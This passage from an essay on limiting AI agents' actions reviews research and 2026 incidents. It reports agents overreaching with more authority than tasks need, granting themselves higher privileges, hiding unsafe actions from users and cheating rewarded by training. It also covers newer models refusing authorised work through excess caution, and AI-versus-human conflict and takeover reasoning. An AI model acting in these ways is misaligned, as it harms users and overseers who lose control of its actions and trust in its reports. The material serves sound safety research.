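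Contracts do better because they create new value. Suppose each side earns 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and wrongly say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, no number of trades is worth more than 300.

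This is more demanding the less often they trade. If they trade once a day, the AI has to value a payoff a year away at 80% or more of the same payoff today, which seems plausible. If they trade once a year, it has to value a payoff a century away at about 94% of the same payoff today.

Even with enough patience, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

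An AI also has to need something that people can provide. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who can do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. People could similarly remain useful to AIs that were better at everything. But AIs can copy themselves, so their time may not be scarce. If they are short of energy instead, and people need the same energy to live, trading with people might not be worth it.

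Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't move to a rival AI, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they will produce later. A patient AI with no rivals would take only part of people's output, because taking everything would leave less to take in future. But that AI has already escaped human control. It has a reason to spare people, but an AI has a reason to keep to the rules only in Thompson's case where people can credibly punish it.

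### Whether better options would make an agent more dangerous

Rights could also raise p, the AI's chance of winning a war, because an AI could use its property to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a hypothetical war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest, each expects 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%. If the AI's chance rose to 90%, it would expect 72% from a war and refuse any smaller share.

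They accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so powerful that it could win a conflict with almost no losses and no longer gained from trade. To prevent this, they would give the AI duties along with its rights, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI toward that level of power, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. These duties are prohibitions rather than restrictions, so they work only while the AI still has something to lose.

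*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that granting rights could be irreversible and could let AIs multiply until they outnumbered people. It objects mainly to rights based on speculative tests for consciousness, and Salib and Goldstein don't use such tests. But the population concern applies to their proposal too, since an AI with money could pay to run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening incident, but that would help only if the AIs weren't yet strong enough to prevent it.

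*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that training produces) and of the computing power they need to exist. If that protection held even after a failed attempt to seize more, it would raise L along with R. This could make the AI more tempted to break its limits, even though it would be better off within them. Suppose the protection raised R from 6 to 8 and L from 0 to 7, with F still at 10. The chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile would fall from 60% to 33%.

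*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping shutdown available. It argues that courts already balance rights against one another, and that existing law would let people shut down a dangerous AI with rights if they followed due process. An AI could then benefit from keeping to its limits, but lose everything if it broke them and was shut down.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, though it acknowledges that this looks risky and would be unpopular. An agent with all the options it wants has no restriction to undo, but its principal loses the protection the restriction provided.

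A principal who knows her agent's goal may be able to do better with a small change to its permitted actions. The assistant that wants an empty inbox values deletion only because it clears messages. Its owner could let it archive each message after replying to it. The inbox would end up just as empty, so the assistant would get the same 10 as from deletion, and the owner would still get the 9 that a reply is worth to her. The assistant would then have no reason to regain the ability to delete, however easy that was. If she let it archive messages without replying, it would do that instead, and her customers would get no answer.

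## Whether agents do better work with fewer actions

Restrictions can also help a trusted agent that shares its principal's goal, because agents make mistakes. An agent that sometimes picks the wrong tool may pick the right one more often from a shorter list. But whoever shortens the list may leave out the right tool, and then the agent will fail.

### When a shorter list helps

Suppose an email assistant has 100 tools and only one is right for the task. It picks whichever tool looks best. Each of the 99 wrong tools independently has probability q of looking better than the right one, so the assistant succeeds with probability (1 − q)⁹⁹.

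The owner could instead have search software choose 10 tools for each task. If the software leaves out the right tool 20% of the time, the assistant succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − q)⁹.

| Chance that a wrong tool looks better (q) | Success with 100 tools | Success with 10 tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.25% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 80% |

The short list doubles the success rate of a careless assistant but makes a careful one fail 20 times as often. In general, cutting N tools to k helps if the software keeps the right tool with probability above (1 − q)^(N − k). For the careful assistant, the software must keep the right tool more than 99.1% of the time.

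Some real tools are more misleading than others. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a test set of 100 tools, some of which are easy to confuse in different ways. One tool searches for emails, while another searches for email IDs. An agent that needs to change an existing calendar event might choose the tool that creates a new one. Other tools come from unrelated fields such as payments, and an agent can probably dismiss those more easily.

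This matters because search software tends to keep the tools that look relevant. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of mistaking each of nine near-duplicates for the right tool, and never mistakes the other 90 wrong tools for it. The assistant then succeeds 39% of the time with the full list. If the software keeps all nine near-duplicates and loses the right tool one time in five, success falls to 31% even though the list is much shorter, because the only wrong tools the software removed were ones the assistant would never have chosen.

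Measurements suggest that most extra tools are fairly harmless. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models on a public collection of tools. The model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% from a list of 640. If the added tools had been as misleading as the first 15, its accuracy would have fallen below 3%.

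The decline is still large enough to matter, and other researchers have found similar declines. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew or as developers added similar tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that showing a model 100 candidates instead of 10 almost guarantees that the right one is among them, but lowers accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points.

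### Small models and large models

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) studied a restriction meant to protect sensitive data. A hospital might not want a language model to write and run its own code on patient records, because the code could leak or corrupt them. The researchers therefore let models use only 100 ready-made tools, each of which did one small job such as averaging a column. They tested 15 open models on 2,063 questions about data files. Easy questions typically took fewer than five tool calls, while hard ones often took more than 15.

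In another experiment, they gave eight of the models only the tools from a known correct solution. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of these models answered correctly.

| Model | Easy, all 100 tools | Easy, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 tools | Hard, needed tools only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xLAM-1B (small) | 11.1 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| xLAM-3B (small) | 46.1 | 56.0 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
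| Qwen3-Next-80B (large) | 94.5 | 90.1 | 77.7 | 70.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (large) | 98.3 | 92.0 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

The small models improved a lot on easy questions, but they still couldn't answer most hard ones even with a perfect list of tools, so choosing tools was only part of their difficulty.

All four large models in the experiment did worse with the short list on easy questions, and three of the four did worse on hard ones. This is surprising because the list always contained every tool needed for a correct solution, so by the formula above it could not have hurt. K and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from flexibility. A question can have several solutions, and a list taken from one of them may rule out the others. It may also leave out tools for recovering from a mistake, such as one that lists a file's columns after the model has misspelled a column name.

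No one could use these lists in practice, because someone has to solve each question before the model can try it. A real shortlist would sometimes omit a needed tool, so it would probably help the small models less and hurt the large ones more.

The ban on writing code was a much heavier restriction for a capable model. On hard questions, gpt-oss-120B scored 94.0% when it could write code and 69.6% when it had only the 100 tools. This comparison favours code because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five other models had reached the same answer by writing code. When the researchers showed the model a correct program as a hint but still made it use the tools, it scored 74.9%.

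xLAM-1B, the smallest model in the table, answered 76.7% of easy questions by writing code, far more than it managed with even the best list of tools. Writing code is a single item on a menu, but it lets a model do more than all 100 tools together. So a principal can't judge how restricted an agent is by counting its tools, and an agent may find one flexible tool easier to use than many narrow ones.

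### Newer models and who picks the list

Better models seem to cope well with long lists of tools. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a messaging service, a shop and a stock-trading program, and gave them access to more than 300 tools. The study varied the number of irrelevant tools, from none to the full set, for four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with the full set, while the more recent Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected.

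The researchers also tried shortening the list automatically. Their software compared the wording of each request with the tools' descriptions and kept the 30 or 60 closest matches. In another version, the model started with only a search tool and looked for others as it needed them.

| Tools shown | Tasks completed by Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed by Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tools | 55% | 42% |
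| 60 closest matches | 28% | 25% |
| 30 closest matches | 13% | 11% |
| Tools the model searched for | 37% | 26% |

The software failed because it searched for tools with wording similar to the request, and many necessary tools don't resemble the request. To send a message, for example, an agent might first have to speed up the network connection, find the recipient's ID and remove a block on the contact, but a search based on "send a message" wouldn't find the tools for those steps.

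Longer tasks make this worse. If software keeps each necessary tool 80% of the time, an agent that needs ten tools will get all of them only 11% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the software would have to keep each tool about 99% of the time. The hardest tasks in ComplexMCP need more than 30 different tools, so a list of 30 is too short for them.

The test had only 47 tasks, so each counts for about two percentage points, and newer models have replaced all four that were tested. But the gap between 55% and 13% is far too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that a crude shortlist can badly hurt a capable agent's performance, but weaker evidence against shortlists in general.

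Better search software helps a great deal. The Alibaba Cloud study compared four search methods, each of which picked 15 tools from a catalogue of 3,616 for the model to choose from. The weakest method, which matched only exact words, listed the right tool 67.7% of the time. The table covers the other three and includes the model's success rate when the right tool was on the list, calculated from the other two figures.

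| Search method | Right tool on the list | Model chose the right tool | Success when it was on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning and exact words | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Meaning only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Method trained on a different set of tools | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

The best method did better because it left out the right tool less often, not because it made the final choice easier. Searching for exact words as well as meaning helped because the tools' names often contained product names. The method trained on other tools had been nearly perfect on those, but not on these, so a principal should test search software on her own tools before relying on it.

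At this scale, the principal has little choice but to shorten the list, because the full list no longer fitted in the model's input once it reached 752 tools. A short list also saves money. Showing the model 15 tools instead of 372 cut the average time to select one from 55.7 seconds to 6.2 and the amount of text processed by a factor of almost 24. Alibaba Cloud was testing its own product, but such savings are to be expected when the model's input is so much shorter.

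Search software can also work less well as the collection it searches grows. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models libraries of 100, 250 or 500 small programs (tools) for solving scientific problems. Across three models, four subjects and two search methods, accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of 24 comparisons. One model's score on materials science fell from 43% to 33%.

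Lu and colleagues call this "tool overload", but their software retrieved only three tools for each step, however big the library was, so the models never had to read a list of 500. More likely, similar tools displaced the right one in the search results, an explanation the paper also suggests. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were already old when the paper appeared. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, 500 tools were still better than none.

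### Removing tools an agent doesn't need

A principal can also permanently remove tools that turn out to be useless. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a way to find them. They define a tool call's marginal utility as the change it makes to the probability that the agent solves its task. Estimating that probability directly would mean rerunning the agent many times, so they had another language model judge whether each call had made success more likely. A tool counts as useful if more of its calls helped than didn't.

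The researchers tested the idea on 25 software-repair tasks. The agents could consult error logs, developers' chat messages and a list of planned work. The judge rated only the logs useful. The researchers then removed tools and counted how many tasks each agent solved.

| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs, chat and planned work | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
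| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Removing the chat and the planned work hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced wasted effort. GPT-5.3-Codex made 87 calls instead of 204, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 43 instead of 104. Removing the logs as well lowered accuracy.

The fall in calls is convincing, but accuracy differed by only three or four tasks, which could be due to chance. The test could also miss the value of a tool that is rarely needed. If a tool is essential for one task in 50, there is a 60% chance that none of 25 tasks will need it. The scoring rule has the same weakness, because it would count a tool as useless if it usually wastes time but is occasionally decisive. An owner who removes a tool after a short trial should therefore make it easy to restore.

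An unnecessary tool can hurt an agent's performance even if the agent never uses it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions that they could answer without help. Adding one related but unnecessary tool cut the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Its drop therefore came mainly from how the tool's presence changed its responses, not from choosing the wrong tool.

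Removing the tool would fix this, but an instruction might too. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, though models then used the tool somewhat less when they did need it.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that the effect of tools depends on how hard the problem is for the model. They had each model attempt school mathematics problems eight times without tools, and called a problem easy if the model got it right at least half the time. Across six leading models, access to tools lowered average accuracy on easy problems from 93.2% to 86.4% but raised it on hard ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. On these averages, providing tools raises overall accuracy if more than about 19% of the problems are hard.

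Luck may explain some of this pattern. A model that solved a problem five times out of eight by luck would probably do worse on its next eight attempts, with or without tools, and an unlucky one would probably do better. But luck is unlikely to explain the larger changes, such as Gemini 3's fall from 98.0% to 86.5% on easy problems.

Ideally, a principal would remove an agent's tools on easy problems and keep them on hard ones, but she may not know in advance which problems are easy. Training can reduce the need for her to decide. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding a model for both answering correctly and using fewer tools cut unnecessary calls by more than 60% without lowering accuracy.

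### Agents that are still learning

Before language-model agents became common, researchers often removed actions to help game-playing systems learn. These systems start by trying actions roughly at random. If a reward requires four particular actions in a row, an agent choosing randomly among ten actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the sequence on a given try, compared with 1 in 625 for an agent choosing among five.

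Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this practice in several video games. The results varied:

- In StarCraft II, removing unnecessary actions helped agents in two of four small games and made no difference in the others.
- In Obstacle Tower, agents learned faster without the option to move backward, which undoes a step forward when an agent is moving at random.
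- In Doom, agents with more ways to move did better in the harder scenarios.
- In most of the Atari games, removing actions made little difference.

Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, adding others back to see whether it improves. This fits later results on language models, where short tool lists mostly helped weak models and often held back strong ones. But restriction helps a game-playing agent by giving it less to explore, whereas it helps a language model that already knows what its tools do by giving it fewer chances to confuse them.

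### People choosing from an AI's shortlist

An AI can also restrict a person's actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people each play ten games in which they fought a wildfire in a forest made up of a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the others.

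An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the software let the player choose only from tiles that scored close to the best one. The researchers varied how close a tile's score had to be, from allowing only the AI's first choice to allowing any burning tile.

With the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The game's reward was minus the number of tiles that caught fire, so presumably about 30% fewer tiles burned than when people chose freely, and the AI alone would have cut the number by about 28%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI's skill. The players added a little, probably because they sometimes chose better than the AI when several tiles had similar scores.

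The settings included a free choice and the AI's choice alone, so the best setting could hardly have done worse than either. The researchers also picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. The difference from the AI alone was statistically significant, but the study used one simple game, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not carry over to real decisions.

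The best length for such a list depends on both the person and the AI. An expert firefighter would probably need a longer list than a beginner, and a much better AI might leave the player with nothing to add. In this game, the AI was trained to pursue the same goal as the players. If it had been trained to protect only one corner of the forest, its list could have left out the tiles that mattered most to the player. The player could ignore bad advice from such an AI, but couldn't choose a tile missing from its list.

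## Whether today's agents keep to the narrower means they are given

A principal who can't tell in advance which tools an agent will need may give it some powerful ones and rely on it to use them only when it has to. The email assistant's owner might give it one tool that reads her calendar and another that searches her whole account, including her mail and files. Either tool can find a free hour for a customer, but the second puts far more at risk if the assistant makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

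### Choosing more authority than a task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether eleven language models choose tools with no more authority than a task needs. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with a request and six tools. Any of the tools can complete the request on its own, but three have more authority than the request needs. For example, an agent enrolling a student in a course can go through the adviser or use an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient.

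The narrow tools always fail the first time the agent calls them, with a harmless error such as a busy server, and work if it calls them again. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and using a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones counts as needless. The table shows how often each model did this, with separate columns for two of the five types of risk.

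| Model | All scenarios | Higher authority, such as administrator access | Wider effects than the task needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
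| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

(The overall rates combine the paper's figures for all five types of risk.)

Every tool was on the agents' list of permitted actions, and their instructions said they could retry or try other tools after a failure, so none of them disobeyed. The benchmark therefore measures which tools a model prefers, not whether it breaks rules.

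GPT-5.2 usually chose a powerful tool only after narrower ones had failed. It chose one at the start in 5 scenarios, in 13 more after one narrow tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed.

A weak preference for narrow tools would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent values finishing the task at 10 points and subtracts 1 point for using needless authority. It picks a narrow tool while it expects every tool to work. After two failures, it may think the last narrow tool has a 60% chance of working and the administrator's tool 95%. The narrow tool is then worth 6 points and the administrator's tool 8.5 after the deduction, so the agent switches. It would stay with the narrow tool only if it subtracted more than 3.5 points for needless authority.

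### Instructions and further training

Yang and colleagues told three small Qwen models to prefer the least authority and to retry before using more. The instructions helped, but less after tools began to fail.

Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the needless use of powerful tools. It cut one Qwen model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The same training cut a Ministral model's needless use only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, because learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to carry out harmless ones with as little authority as possible.

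Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed the models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning with a basic reward of 1 for finishing with narrow tools alone and −1 for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one point.

However, in both training and the test, the narrow tools failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning that a second try succeeds, which wouldn't help during a long outage.

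Even after training, Qwen3-8B used the powerful tools needlessly in more than a quarter of scenarios. Removing those tools would have cut every model's rate of needless use to zero, and all of these tasks would still have been possible. But a real principal seldom knows that the narrow tools will always be enough.

### Refusing in words and refusing in action

A principal can also forbid an action without removing the tool that makes it possible. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

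Two models each received the same 250 requests, 50 of each of five kinds, in three settings, for a total of 1,500 tests. In the first setting, the model had no tools and could only write a reply. In the other two, it could make transfers, and the software let forbidden transfers through in one setting and blocked them in the other. The table shows how often the models made or attempted a forbidden transfer when they had tools.

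| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never wrote anything that broke the rules, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports perfect compliance for both models.

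The 85% figure is one model's rate on one kind of request. Both models were old by 2026, and the study covers a single task. The comparison is uneven because a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, whatever it intends. The study is good evidence that a model's refusal in text doesn't show how it will act with tools, but weaker evidence that having tools changes what it is trying to do.

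Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hid much of the danger. On the requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of tests and completed one in 41%. But the software allowed forbidden transfers in exactly half of the tests with tools, so a completion rate of half the attempt rate may show only that the model tried equally often whether or not transfers were blocked. They are still right that someone who counts only completed violations will think a blocked agent is better behaved than it is.

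How developers describe tools to a model may explain part of the gap between what it says and what it does. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

They then measured a signal inside the model that is associated with refusal. In the chatbot format, a random harmful request produced a stronger signal than a random harmless one 92.7% of the time. Adding the agent's instructions and tool descriptions cut this to 74.0%. Most of the drop came from the structured, code-like format in which developers usually write the descriptions. Rewriting the same content as plain text raised the figure to 88.5%.

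Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. The model first judges a request with the tools described in plain text, and receives them in the usual format only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. So at least some of the unsafe behaviour that appears when a model gets tools comes from how developers present them, not from the model's tendency to use them.

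### Newer models hold back more, sometimes too much

Newer models do much better at avoiding unauthorised actions. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, gave agents pairs of tasks that used the same tools. One task in each pair looked risky but was authorised, while the other looked routine but involved an action that nobody had authorised. These are the results for five of the 17 systems they tested:

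| Model | Unauthorised tasks handled safely | Authorised tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.5 would still go wrong on about 5 in 1,000 unauthorised tasks, and it left most of the authorised ones unfinished. The benchmark pairs tasks of similar difficulty, so much of the failure to finish authorised tasks probably comes from caution rather than lack of skill.

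The software around the model also affects the results. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised tasks when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, with almost no difference in safety. Across ten systems, a separate module that reconsidered each decision in light of what the agent had learned so far raised completion by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety by 5.4 points.

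If an agent's caution prevents this much useful work, it is a poor substitute for restricting the agent's actions. A principal who has already removed the dangerous actions can accept an agent that hesitates less.

### Withholding a tool and judging each use

A principal can withhold a dangerous tool from an agent until the agent needs it, or leave the tool available and have something judge each attempt to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a method for withholding the tool, called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. It addresses the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a trustworthy program into misusing authority it didn't need.

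The method requires a developer to label each tool with a level of risk, the facts it needs, the facts it produces and the facts that would authorise its use. Before each step, the software does the following:

1. It finds the best sequence of tools for reaching the goal, counting both the number of steps and the risk.
2. It selects the tools that could come next in that sequence.
3. It shows the agent a selected tool t only if risk(t) is low or auth(t) ⊆ s.

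Here s is the set of facts established so far, and auth(t) is the set of facts that authorise tool t. If an authorising fact is missing, the software offers a tool that can establish it, such as one that asks the user for confirmation. If no such tool exists, the software stops and asks for help.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise an email from Dana. The assistant never gets the sending tool, because no step needs it. If the owner asks for a reply instead, the assistant can search, read and write a draft, but it can send the reply only after the software has confirmed the recipient.

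The software picks the sequence of tools with the lowest score. Each step adds 1, plus its risk (0 for a low-risk tool, 4 for a high-risk one) multiplied by a weight that the principal chooses. With a weight of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software prefers a safe route of four steps, which scores 4. With a weight of 0.5, the high-risk step scores only 3, so the software picks it instead. But the software won't show the agent a tool that is unauthorised, as this one is, so the agent gets stuck. In the researchers' test, a weight of 0.5 cut the share of tasks completed from 100% to 89%.

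The researchers also tested Risk-Aware Causal Gating against attackers who hide instructions in an email or file, using a simple program that obeyed any hidden instruction whenever it had the right tool. The attacks always worked when the program had access to all the tools, worked 25% of the time when it had only those useful for the next step, and never worked with Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Harmful calls also fell from 25% to zero for each of seven language models, all of which still completed every task that needed a dangerous tool.

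Both results follow from the experiment's design. The 25% arises because the researchers gave 20 of the 80 tasks a dangerous shortcut, and the zero arises because no model can call a tool that isn't there. The experiment shows that the software applies its rule correctly and doesn't block needed tools, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

The guarantee holds only if the software accepts authorising facts from trusted sources, such as the user or a verified record, and never from the text of an email. When Iyer and Babu let attackers forge these facts, the success rate returned to 25%. Wrong risk labels would also weaken the method, and it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool once properly authorised. For example, an assistant allowed to reply to Dana could still attach the wrong file.

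Checking each attempt can be just as strong if the check is a fixed rule that the agent can't influence, such as a mail server's rule rejecting every message to an outside address. The server can also record the attempt, so the owner learns that her assistant tried to send the message.

The difference matters when the judge can make mistakes. Suppose it catches 99% of forbidden attempts. An agent that makes one attempt in every 1,000 tasks will succeed once in 100,000 tasks. An agent that makes an attempt in 82% of tasks, as Llama did on the arithmetic requests, will succeed about once in 122 tasks. Withholding the tool protects the owner equally well against both agents.

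Monitoring is still useful when a principal can't withhold a tool without stopping the work. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, then replayed cases in which one of its models had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity.

### Harmless errors

An agent may also overreach because its task has gone wrong. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran agents 2,000 times on simple tasks that hit an ordinary error, such as a missing file or web page, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 runs, or about 65%, the agent did something unsafe that the researchers' grading system rated as medium or high severity. The agents did not report about half of this behaviour to the user.

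The software around the model again made a large difference. When GPT-5 lacked permission to open a file it had to summarise, it gave itself higher privileges in 1 of 18 runs with each of two agent programs, 6 with a third and 14 with a fourth. It needed no password to do this on the test machine, so the researchers had left this action in its action space.

The rate in everyday use is probably lower than 65%, because the researchers made sure that every task included an error. A language model also did most of the grading. But missing files and web pages are common, and a principal can't prevent them all.

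### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had similarly taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
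| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 19 actions weren't independent, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. It found no resulting real-world harm and says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

OpenAI disclosed six cases of its own in September, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The incidents took place between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June, and OpenAI often didn't discover them until months later. It rated two of the four newest cases critical.

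Agents have also overreached in ordinary use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man whose AI assistant went beyond a gym's booking limits and then caused another customer to lose a place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and was deceptive.

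These counts show that the behaviour happens, but not how common it is. Nobody has published the total number of tasks from which OpenAI's or METR's cases come. AISI does give a total, but only for one unusual test. Companies also choose what to disclose, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

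### Why agents overreach

Agents might overreach because they have a general drive to gain or regain options, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. They might instead be too persistent about finishing their task, or their principals might have given them too much access.

Persistence is the cause with the most evidence. In 48 of the 53 cases where GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool it didn't need, a narrower one had already failed. Jha and colleagues compared runs with and without errors and found that agents' unsafe behaviour was linked to their search for a way around the problem. AISI also lists persistence as a cause, and says some of its agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the task by the intended route. But other agents acted the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

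Training could easily produce this kind of persistence. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio's view that OpenAI's training probably rewarded cheating, because a scoring program rewards any cheating it doesn't detect. Suppose an agent can solve a task 20% of the time honestly and 90% of the time by cheating, and the program detects half of the cheats. Cheating is then rewarded 45% of the time, more than twice as often as honest work. If the agent could solve the task honestly 80% of the time, honest work would be rewarded more often than cheating. Such training would therefore teach an agent to cheat mainly on tasks it can rarely solve honestly.

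Excessive access makes overreach possible but does not explain why an agent overreaches. GPT-5 had the same access to the test machine with all four agent programs, yet it raised its privileges far more often with one of them. Access is still the easiest cause to remove. AISI and OpenAI have both applied least privilege after an agent misused access it may not have needed. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

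There is much less evidence of a general drive to gain options. We would expect an agent with such a drive to take extra authority even when its narrow tools work, and to prefer tools with wider effects. In ToolPrivBench, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet rarely did either. Their highest rates were 16.5% and 6.6%, respectively, for making lasting changes when temporary ones would do. This could be an attempt to keep options for later, or the agents could be treating a permanent fix as better work.

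AISI reports that none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox in 122 runs. This is mildly reassuring, but even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of attempts of up to about 2.5%. The agents also had less reason to try because they already had open internet access.

The evidence can't rule out such a drive, because an agent that seeks access to finish a task is already treating options as a useful means. To test whether an agent would also seek options its task doesn't need, researchers could give it an easy task and reliable narrow tools, then offer it lasting access to something unrelated in exchange for a few extra steps. An agent that only wanted to finish its task would have no reason to accept.
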